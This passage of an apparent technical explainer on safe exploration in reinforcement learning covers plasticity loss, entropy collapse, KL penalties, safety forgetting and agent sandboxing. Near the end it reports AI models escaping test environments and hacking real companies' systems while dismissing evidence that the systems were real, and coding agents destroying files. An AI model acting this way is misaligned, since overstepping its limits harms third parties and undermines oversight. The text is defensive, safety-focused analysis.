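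Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents have the same problem. Their agents balanced a simulated pole in three versions of the task, which differed only in how the experimenters mixed the sensor readings. Although the agents kept practising every earlier version in equal shares, with all four algorithms tested, performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or fully.

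For two of the algorithms, the loss came from the route that training took. When the researchers moved the weights in a straight line from their values before a switch to their values after it, performance on the first version stayed about the same all the way. The same is true in the braking example, where the two weights add up to 2 everywhere on the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, −1), so the force on the flat never changes. But an agent can't follow that line, because it has to train to find out where the line ends.

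For safe exploration, the low point matters even if the agent recovers. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, include it in their accounting for agents that learn first from recorded data and then from their own actions:

$$\text{best performance} = \text{prior} + \text{stability} + \text{plasticity}$$

The prior is the performance of the pretrained policy or of the recorded behaviour, whichever is better. Stability is the lowest performance during further training minus the prior, and plasticity is the rise from the lowest performance to the highest. Added together, the three give the highest performance. If a robot starts at 60 points, falls to 20 and then reaches 90, its stability is −40 and its plasticity is 70. If another starts at 60 but falls only to 55 before reaching 90, its stability is −5 and its plasticity is 35. Both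 robots end up equally good, but the first performed much worse during part of its training. It also scores higher on plasticity only because it fell further, so plasticity alone is a poor measure of learning ability.

The same study predicted that training should protect whichever source is better, the pretrained policy or the recorded data. The prediction held in 45 of 63 settings, and the opposite was true in three.

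### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) made loss of plasticity widely known. In one of its tests, a simulated robot called the "slippery ant" walked on ground whose friction changed every 2 million steps to a random value between 0.02 and 2. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) repeats this test and summarizes the original results. In the original test, the robot's performance with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, collapsed after about 4 million steps. Changing how the algorithm averages past updates delayed the collapse, and a penalty on large weights prevented it. Adding *continual backpropagation*, which repeatedly gives new random values to a small share of little-used weights, produced the best results.

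One suspected cause is *dormant neurons*. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If an update makes the input negative for everything the agent observes, the neuron always outputs zero, and training can no longer adjust the weights that feed it. Other suspected causes are weights that have grown very large and a loss of variety in what the neurons represent. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (*AltNet*, 2026) write that none of these explains every case. They point out that reinforcement learning is especially prone to the problem, even when the task never changes. As the policy improves, the agent encounters different states, and it learns partly from its own predictions of future reward, which also keep changing.

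Plasticity loss is worse in some settings than in others. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, and finds less plasticity loss when the world changes gradually. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks with fewer connections kept learning without other interventions, while fully connected ones lost plasticity.

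### Resets and the untrained network

The most direct remedy is to reset the network by replacing its weights with new random ones. The agent then relearns from its *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. This often improves final performance, but the agent acts on an untrained network until it has relearned. If a freshly reset robot on the ledge were equally likely to choose each of its four moves, it would have a 25% chance of going over on its first pass.

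Partial resets change less of the learner at once than full resets do. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes ReDo, which resets only dormant neurons, and ReGraMa, which resets neurons whose learning signal is weak. Another method, RDE, keeps several networks, resets one at a time and chooses each action by a vote among them. Its performance still drops after resets, because the vote can select the action of a network that has just been reset.

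AltNet avoids this by never letting a freshly reset network act:

1. One network acts and learns, while a second learns only from the first one's experience and the shared replay buffer.
2. After a fixed interval, the second network takes control.
3. The first network is now free, so the algorithm resets it, and it learns by watching until the next switch.

With one learning update per step, the networks switch every 100,000 steps. Maheshwari and colleagues compared four methods on simulated robots that run, hop and walk. The table shows the return averaged over a million training steps and four tasks, so slow learning and sudden drops both lower the score.

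| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| No resets (SAC) | 430 | 409 |
| Full resets | 467 | 565 |
| RDE | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet outperformed RDE by only about 6%, but its learning curves did not have the sharp drops of the other two reset methods. It also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. Over 10 million steps with a walking robot, it earned nearly twice as much reward as PPO alone, while full resets caused performance to collapse.

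AltNet's performance fell noticeably when the researchers cut the replay buffer from a million steps to 400,000, so a robot that learns for years might need a very large buffer. It also fell when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, so the switching has to continue.

The evidence for safety is indirect because the researchers measured return, not accidents. A network that takes control has learned from its twin's actions but has not acted since its reset. It may get the same return as its twin but take a different route past the ledge.

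### Noise can hurt or help

Most experiments on plasticity use simulators with perfect sensors. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to the observations or actions of three simulated robots. To measure plasticity, they regularly gave a network new random targets and recorded the share of its error it removed in a fixed number of updates. A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8.

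On the two harder tasks, plasticity was lower when observations were noisier, and the robots that lost the most plasticity tended to perform worst. The largest drop in plasticity came early in training. Periodic resets helped more as observation noise increased, but with noisy actions they helped by about the same amount at every noise level.

On the easiest task, noise had the opposite effect and left the networks more plastic on average. The researchers suggest that the noise kept them from settling too early on simple behaviour.

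In the worst case, a four-legged robot with very noisy observations, the network's predictions of future reward grew out of control and training never recovered. Resets prevented this separate failure as well, so their success under noise does not show that lost plasticity was the main problem. The study used five training runs per setting, which is few for comparing methods that often fail completely.

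### Lost plasticity and exploration

Losing plasticity can also narrow exploration. An exploring agent's target keeps changing, because whatever it has just learned about is no longer worth exploring. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested this in a U-shaped maze without rewards, where the agent had to keep heading for places it was still uncertain about. Without resets, the share of dormant neurons grew and the agent eventually stopped reaching new parts of the maze.

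*Soft resets* kept it going. At regular intervals, they move the weights $\theta$ part of the way towards new random values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, resetting a weight of 5 with a new random value of 0 gives 4. Stronger resets led to wider exploration. Diaz-Bone and colleagues applied the resets only to the parts of the agent that handle exploration, so its estimates of the task's own rewards stayed intact. However, the exploring policy also chooses the agent's actions during training, so each reset makes the agent's behaviour a little more random.

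The effect can also run the other way. A PPO agent that controls motors usually draws each movement from a bell curve centered on its preferred one. The curve's width, $\sigma$, tends to shrink during training, so the agent explores less. Grieco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this shrinkage also makes learning unstable. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the size of the corrections grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$, and the sharpness of the surface that training descends grows as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls to a tenth of its starting value, the sharpness rises about a hundredfold, so a step size that used to work can become far too large.

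Results from the slippery ant support this. When the researchers made $\sigma$ change as it does under the penalty on large weights, ordinary PPO did about as well as PPO with the penalty. Shrinking the step size along with $\sigma$ prevented the collapse, but the robot got stuck at just over 2,000 points, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. So preventing a collapse is not enough to keep an agent adaptable. The ranking of the remedies also changed when the trained robots acted without random variation, with the continual backpropagation version scoring 20% lower than the one with only the penalty.

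They then trained a robot arm to reach for targets, locked the joint at its base, and let it continue learning in simulation. Resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value let the arm adapt within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm with 50 targets, this policy scored 0.045 on average, against about −0.01 for policies trained without the reset. The test on the real arm used one trained policy per method, and the theory covers only PPO with Gaussian policies. Another drawback is that a larger $\sigma$ makes the robot move more randomly during training, just when it has to cope with a damaged joint.

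### Influence in both directions

Plasticity so far has meant the ability of a network to learn. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it by behaviour instead, as the information that flows from an agent's observations $O$ to its actions $A$. Empowerment, the agent's influence on what it observes, is the flow in the opposite direction. Here it means the influence that the agent's actual policy has, not the most that any policy could have. If the agent acts first, the two flows over $n$ steps are

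$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}), \qquad \mathcal{E} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term of $\mathcal{P}$ is the number of bits that past observations reveal about the next action, beyond what past actions already reveal, so an agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity.

Abel and colleagues proved that the two flows compete. Together they make up all the information that the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations share. Neither sequence can share more than it can hold, so

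$$\mathcal{E} + \mathcal{P} = I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) \le n\log_2\min(|A|,|O|)$$

where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The bound is *tight*, which means that some agents reach it.

Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, numbered 0 to $n$, each with a light and a lever. In room $i$, the lever works with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The version here has five rooms and a simplified lever, with which the mouse asks for "on" or "off" at every step. In room 2, the mouse gets what it asked for three times out of four, because the lever works half the time and the coin agrees with the mouse in half of the other cases. The table shows the maximum of each flow, in bits per step.

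| Room | Lever works | Mouse's influence on the light | Light's influence on the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | always | 1 | 0 |

The mouse reaches the first maximum by asking for "on" or "off" at random, and the second by always asking for whatever it last saw. If the coin slowly becomes biased, a mouse in room 0 can detect the change, but a mouse in room 4 can't, because it sees only its own choices.

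An agent can have as much plasticity in this sense as possible and learn nothing useful, like a mouse that copies a random light. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out how to maximize plasticity, then let an agent with that goal choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action took it to a random square. It headed for the random room, much as a surprise-seeking agent heads for a noisy television. In a smaller test with two states, the best policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

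The definition also gives every agent zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. A robot may learn the whole layout of a maze where nothing happens by chance, but its past actions determine everything it sees, so its observations add no information. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or internal state instead. They leave a full account of the stability-plasticity dilemma to later work, so the theorem does not show that a network must forget old skills to learn new ones.

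The bound applies only when both flows cover the same stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between them rather than settle for a fixed compromise. A delivery robot could spend an hour watching how people move through a corridor, then drive through it on a route it has chosen.

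## Exploration and drift in the training of language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning faces much the same problem as the robot that had to learn to brake on a ramp. It has to try answers it rarely gives, and every update that makes a new answer more likely can damage an ability it already has.

The model writes one *token* (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the next state as the current state with that token added. Only the choice of token is random, so all exploration comes from that choice.

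GRPO, a widely used algorithm, learns from these random choices in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

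If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A right answer therefore has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it. A group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including one that the model gives 1% of the time, but only a 0.16% chance of including one that it gives 0.01% of the time.

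Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, found this limit when they trained a model to write database queries. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7% when it always chose the most probable token, but the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 76.9% to 77.2%. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. Training on worked solutions, some of which the model had written while shown the correct query, raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts to 81.3%.

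### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one between tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Researchers usually report the average over all the tokens in the model's answers. The average would be 0.25 if about one token in three were an even choice between two options and the rest were certain.

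Average entropy is an imperfect measure of exploration. A model that words the same wrong solution in twenty ways has high entropy but explores very little. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that neither the entropy of tokens nor that of whole answers shows whether the likely answers are correct.

### The KL penalty

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

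$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

Here $y$ is a whole answer, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one purpose of the penalty is to protect against errors in a learned reward, which a model could otherwise exploit by giving strange answers that score well.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, use in their analysis:

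$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a good answer has a starting probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the good answer's 0.01 by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which gives 220. The other answers' total stays at 0.99, so the good answer's new probability is $220/(220+0.99)$, about 99.6%. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the probability rises only to about 2.7%.

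| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Good answer that starts at 1% | Good answer that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The change is steep because the penalty for always giving one answer can be smaller or larger than the reward, depending on $\beta$. If the answer started at 1%, always giving it means a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence, which is 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$, less than the reward of 1, and 4.6 at $\beta = 1$. These probabilities hold at the optimum, which training may never reach, because the model must produce the one-in-a-million answer before it can learn from it.

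### Entropy collapse

In *entropy collapse*, the policy becomes almost deterministic early in training and the model stops finding new answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed this in eleven open models that they trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers summarized the relation between performance $R$ and entropy as

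$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than $b-a$. If entropy starts at 0.6, losing 73% of it uses up 79% of the possible gain by this formula.

Entropy falls when training reinforces answers that were already likely. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%, so its entropy is 0.50. If an update raises the first to 90%, entropy drops to 0.33. If it raises the second to 30% instead, entropy rises to 0.61. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for policy-gradient methods in general, which include GRPO. A capable model's likely answers are more often right than its unlikely ones, so most updates lower entropy.

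In one run in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), entropy started at about 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. Scarce data make the collapse worse. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), entropy was much lower when training on 32 examples than on 1,000, and mixing in general questions from outside the subject partly restored it.

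A safeguard in GRPO also lowers entropy. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%. A token at 80% can then rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the limit mainly restricts rare choices. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing this upper limit raised entropy and removing the matching lower limit reduced it. Petrenko and colleagues found that storing the model's outputs in a common 16-bit format causes rounding errors that make increases look larger than they are, so rare tokens reach the limit too soon.

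Several remedies act on the updates. Cui and colleagues' *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens that drive the collapse most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' guide to their code, this kept entropy at over ten times the level of ordinary GRPO. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Xu and colleagues instead rescale the updates so that those that lower entropy balance those that raise it. If the first group totals 3 and the second totals 1, their method halves the first and multiplies the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5.

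### Entropy explosion

Too much entropy is also harmful. In an *entropy explosion*, the policy becomes so random that its answers degrade into noise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes both failures in one project. The entropy of Verma's search agent collapsed at step 30, and the next two versions had the opposite problem, which he calls the "Entropy-Explosion Trap".

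One possible cause is the *entropy bonus*, a traditional remedy for collapse that adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward. Xu and colleagues warn that, late in training, it can make entropy grow too much and outweigh the task. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why. Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty toward a reference that gives every action equal probability, and for a language model such a reference produces gibberish.

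Suppose there are 100,000 possible answers and only one earns a reward of 1. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy gives the good answer a probability of only 18%, because the bonus also rewards spreading probability over the 99,999 bad ones. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the probability is 99.6% if the reference model assigned the good answer 1%. *PAEC* (2026) avoids constant pressure towards randomness by applying a penalty only when entropy falls below a floor. With a floor of 0.2, the penalty is zero at an entropy of 0.3 and $(0.2-0.1)^2 = 0.01$ at an entropy of 0.1.

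However, higher entropy is not always better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

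The same study recorded a breakdown under Clip-Cov, another of Cui and colleagues' remedies. The model solved 60.8% of the problems in the same test at step 3,600, but its accuracy fell to 0.2% within another 400 steps and did not recover. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer in a group fails, the model has almost no differences in score to learn from. The robots that had pushed their objects out of reach were stuck for the same reason, but researchers can restore the language model from a saved copy.

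### How a small penalty can preserve exploration

A KL penalty can help preserve exploration because it keeps the model close to its starting policy, which limits how much the policy narrows. Suppose a question has two right answers, with starting probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. Without a penalty, a model gets full reward whether it uses both answers or only one. The more common answer comes up ten times as often, so training reinforces it faster, and the rarer one can disappear.

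With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy keeps the ten-to-one ratio, giving the two correct answers probabilities of 90.5% and 9.1% and wrong answers the remaining 0.4%. The model has learned the task and still uses the second solution often enough to build on it. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy would also keep both solutions, but 97% of its answers would be wrong. So the penalty must be small enough for the reward to outweigh it where answers differ in quality. It then mostly affects the choice between equally good answers.

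Kakkar and colleagues tested this with a smaller model. One configuration had no KL penalty, and the other used a $\beta$ of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

| | No penalty | Small, temporary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entropy at the end | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Progress | stalled after entropy collapsed, within 40 steps | continued past step 100 |

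The model with the penalty was also about 2 percentage points more accurate. This result comes from one comparison on one task, and Cui and colleagues found that ordinary KL penalties and entropy bonuses did not work well in their mathematics runs. A penalty cannot add variety that the reference model lacks. Kakkar and colleagues' larger model started with an entropy of just 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 despite the penalty.

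*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's errors grew during training when rewards were rare and there was no KL penalty. The penalty in that paper measured distance from the policy that had just produced the training data, not from a fixed reference. It therefore prevented the model from making too many updates on outdated answers, but it would not have stopped a slow drift over many rounds.

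### RL's razor

A model that moves away from its starting point can also forget older skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce answers from a fixed collection. They taught a language model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a robot policy to pick up a can, then tested both on older skills. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, even without a KL penalty.

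Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model from its original policy. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it reweights answers the model already gives. They illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counts as a right answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network starts with probabilities of 70% for "4", 9% for "2", 1% for "0" and 20% for odd digits. The nearest perfect policy drops the odd digits and scales up the rest to 87.5%, 11.25% and 1.25%. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.22. If the supervised labels are "0" for every even digit, the policy that matches them has a KL divergence of 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with rewards of only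 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest policy that always succeeds.

In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. The size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%. When the researchers chose the supervised labels to minimize the divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old skills.

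### A different explanation

Chen and colleagues also found that Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the changes in accuracy for the largest Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small gain.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | RL: gain | RL: loss on other tasks |
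|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They attribute the difference to *on-policy data*, meaning answers the model itself produces as it learns. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models also forgot little or nothing under supervised training when they wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data and learned from the correct ones. Using only answers the model wrote before training was not enough.

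Shenfeld and colleagues agree that on-policy data help, but they think the benefit comes from keeping the divergence small. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between divergence and forgetting (0.52). In one case, a small Llama model that learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers diverged less than one that learned from a larger model's answers (39 against 48), but lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). They estimated each divergence from just 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Still, divergence on the new task looks like a useful but imperfect warning sign of forgetting in language models.

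Both accounts predict forgetting when the new task is very unlike what the model already does. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the target was far enough from the starting policy.

### When safety behaviour drifts

The skills a model can lose include its safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, though less in the larger models. Helpfulness also fell in all the models at a KL divergence of around 0.3 per token.

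A developer could limit this with a KL penalty toward the safety-trained model, but whoever fine-tunes the model later may not use one. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore try to make the safety training itself more robust. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy that would keep a high reward even after the most damaging change within a given KL divergence. This amounts to maximizing

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

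where a smaller $\lambda$ gives bad answers more weight. Suppose one model always earns 0.8 for safety, and another earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.2$, however, it scores only 0.45 and the first scores 0.8. The second model already gives some unsafe answers, and a small shift in its probabilities could make them common.

FRPO preserved safety better than ordinary GRPO in several kinds of later fine-tuning. It also helped with other skills. When the researchers trained models on mathematics and then on programming, those trained with FRPO kept 22% higher accuracy in mathematics. The protection covers only changes within the chosen distance. It also preserves whatever the first reward measured, so if that reward missed a kind of unsafe answer, FRPO does not train the model to avoid it.

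### Exploration by a finished model

All of this concerns exploration during training, when each sampled answer can change the weights. A finished model explores with fixed weights. It learns by acting, observing the results and keeping them in its working text, so if it loses that text, it has to learn those results again.

Policy entropy is a poor measure of this second kind of exploration. A model that always tries ten unfamiliar buttons in the same order, and notes what each one does, has zero entropy but explores thoroughly. A model that presses them at random has high entropy but may press the same button five times. Entropy collapse can therefore stop a model from improving in training without preventing it from investigating new situations afterwards.

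*ARC-AGI-3* tests how well models explore after training. Its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

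The 30-point gap between Astra's two results means the setup around a model can strongly affect how well it explores. The scores measure competence but not caution, because a wrong move in a game harms nobody. A model that has learned to press buttons to find out what they do could cause damage if it did the same with access to real systems.

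## Choosing what an agent may try, and where

A designer who wants an agent to learn something new can work through six questions in order:

1. Can the trial happen in a simulator or a closed test environment?
2. If not, can somebody undo it?
3. Can the agent measure the possible harm as a cost?
4. Is there a competent person to ask?
5. What should the agent do when its model of the world stops fitting?
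6. Which drives should it not have?

A mistake in a closed environment harms nobody, and a mistake that somebody can undo only wastes time. A yes to an early question therefore leaves less harm for the later questions to address, but the last two matter regardless of the other answers.

Consider two agents. A warehouse robot carries bins to the packing tables and has to learn a shorter route through the loading bay, where people move pallets and the dock ends in a drop. A language model that operates a computer has to merge duplicate customer records in an old order system it has never used, which has no manual.

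### A closed place to practise

The robot can start in a simulator built from the floor plan, where it can fall off the dock repeatedly without damage. The simulator probably gets the floor's grip and people's movements wrong, so the robot next practises in the real bay on a Sunday, with nobody inside and a barrier along the edge. The software agent can practise on a copy of the order system filled with invented customers.

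That copy is safe only if it is cut off from real systems. If its settings include the password for the company's real mail server, a test merge could email real people. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their test environments had not contained their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

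Somebody has to check that a test environment is isolated before a software agent starts running in it. A simple program inside the environment can try to reach the mail server and a few outside addresses, and the trial should go ahead only if every attempt fails. Even then, a capable agent may find a way out that the program did not try. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported such a case, in which several models broke out of an isolated environment.

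In the Claude incidents, the models had evidence that they were on the real internet but often discounted it. One model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to fresh copies of that model one at a time, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, though in most reruns it continued. A third recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. This model was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

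Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning, but it later withdrew that judgement. It also suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, practice in closed environments could make an agent careless outside them. None of the exercises' instructions listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. The software agent's instructions should therefore list the systems it may change, and forbid changes to any other system even if the agent thinks that system is simulated.

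### What somebody can undo

On a working day, the robot can undo a wrong turn by driving back, provided it checked for a way back before setting out. The barrier at the dock should stay, or a safety filter should block any move towards the edge, because nobody can undo a fall.

Software is easier to restore, but only if somebody has prepared for it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have. Among the cases where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial work and 40% were not fully recoverable. People are more likely to report disasters, so these shares do not show how common permanent damage is. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending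 an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions would take two or three irreversible ones on average.

It can be hard to tell in advance which actions those are. A standard command for clearing temporary files may delete only those files in one project and all the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file inside the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore built a system, Caper, that tries each command before approving it:

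1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and records what changes.
3. A separate language model compares the recorded effects with the user's request.
4. If the effects are acceptable, the system keeps them. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In a second benchmark, which hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

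Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email, and with the network off, nobody learns how an outside system would have responded. For the order system, the company can take a snapshot before each batch of merges and hold all outgoing email in a queue, so that it can cancel a mistaken email until somebody releases it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that likewise holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject it.

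### Harm that the agent can count

The robot can have a daily limit of, say, three bumps into shelves, but hitting a person or crossing the line in front of the dock needs a limit that applies at every step. The robot should also count hard braking near people, since collisions with them should be too rare to learn from.

The software agent can count the records it changes and the emails it queues. A cap of 20 merges a day limits a misunderstanding to 20 merges before somebody checks the results. But these counts miss harm that changes nothing in the system, such as the agent reading salary files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. An agent that merges customer records needs names and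 addresses, so the company should not give it access to salaries.

### When to try, ask or leave it

Suppose a trial gains $G$ if it works and loses $L$ if it fails, and it fails with probability $p$. Asking somebody who knows the answer costs $c$, and the agent then goes ahead only if the trial will work. On average,

$$\text{try} = (1-p)G - pL, \qquad \text{ask} = (1-p)G - c, \qquad \text{leave it} = 0$$

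Asking is better than trying if $c$ is less than the expected loss, $pL$, and better than leaving the matter alone if $c$ is less than the expected gain, $(1-p)G$. The table uses invented numbers, in minutes of work, and assumes a question takes 5 minutes.

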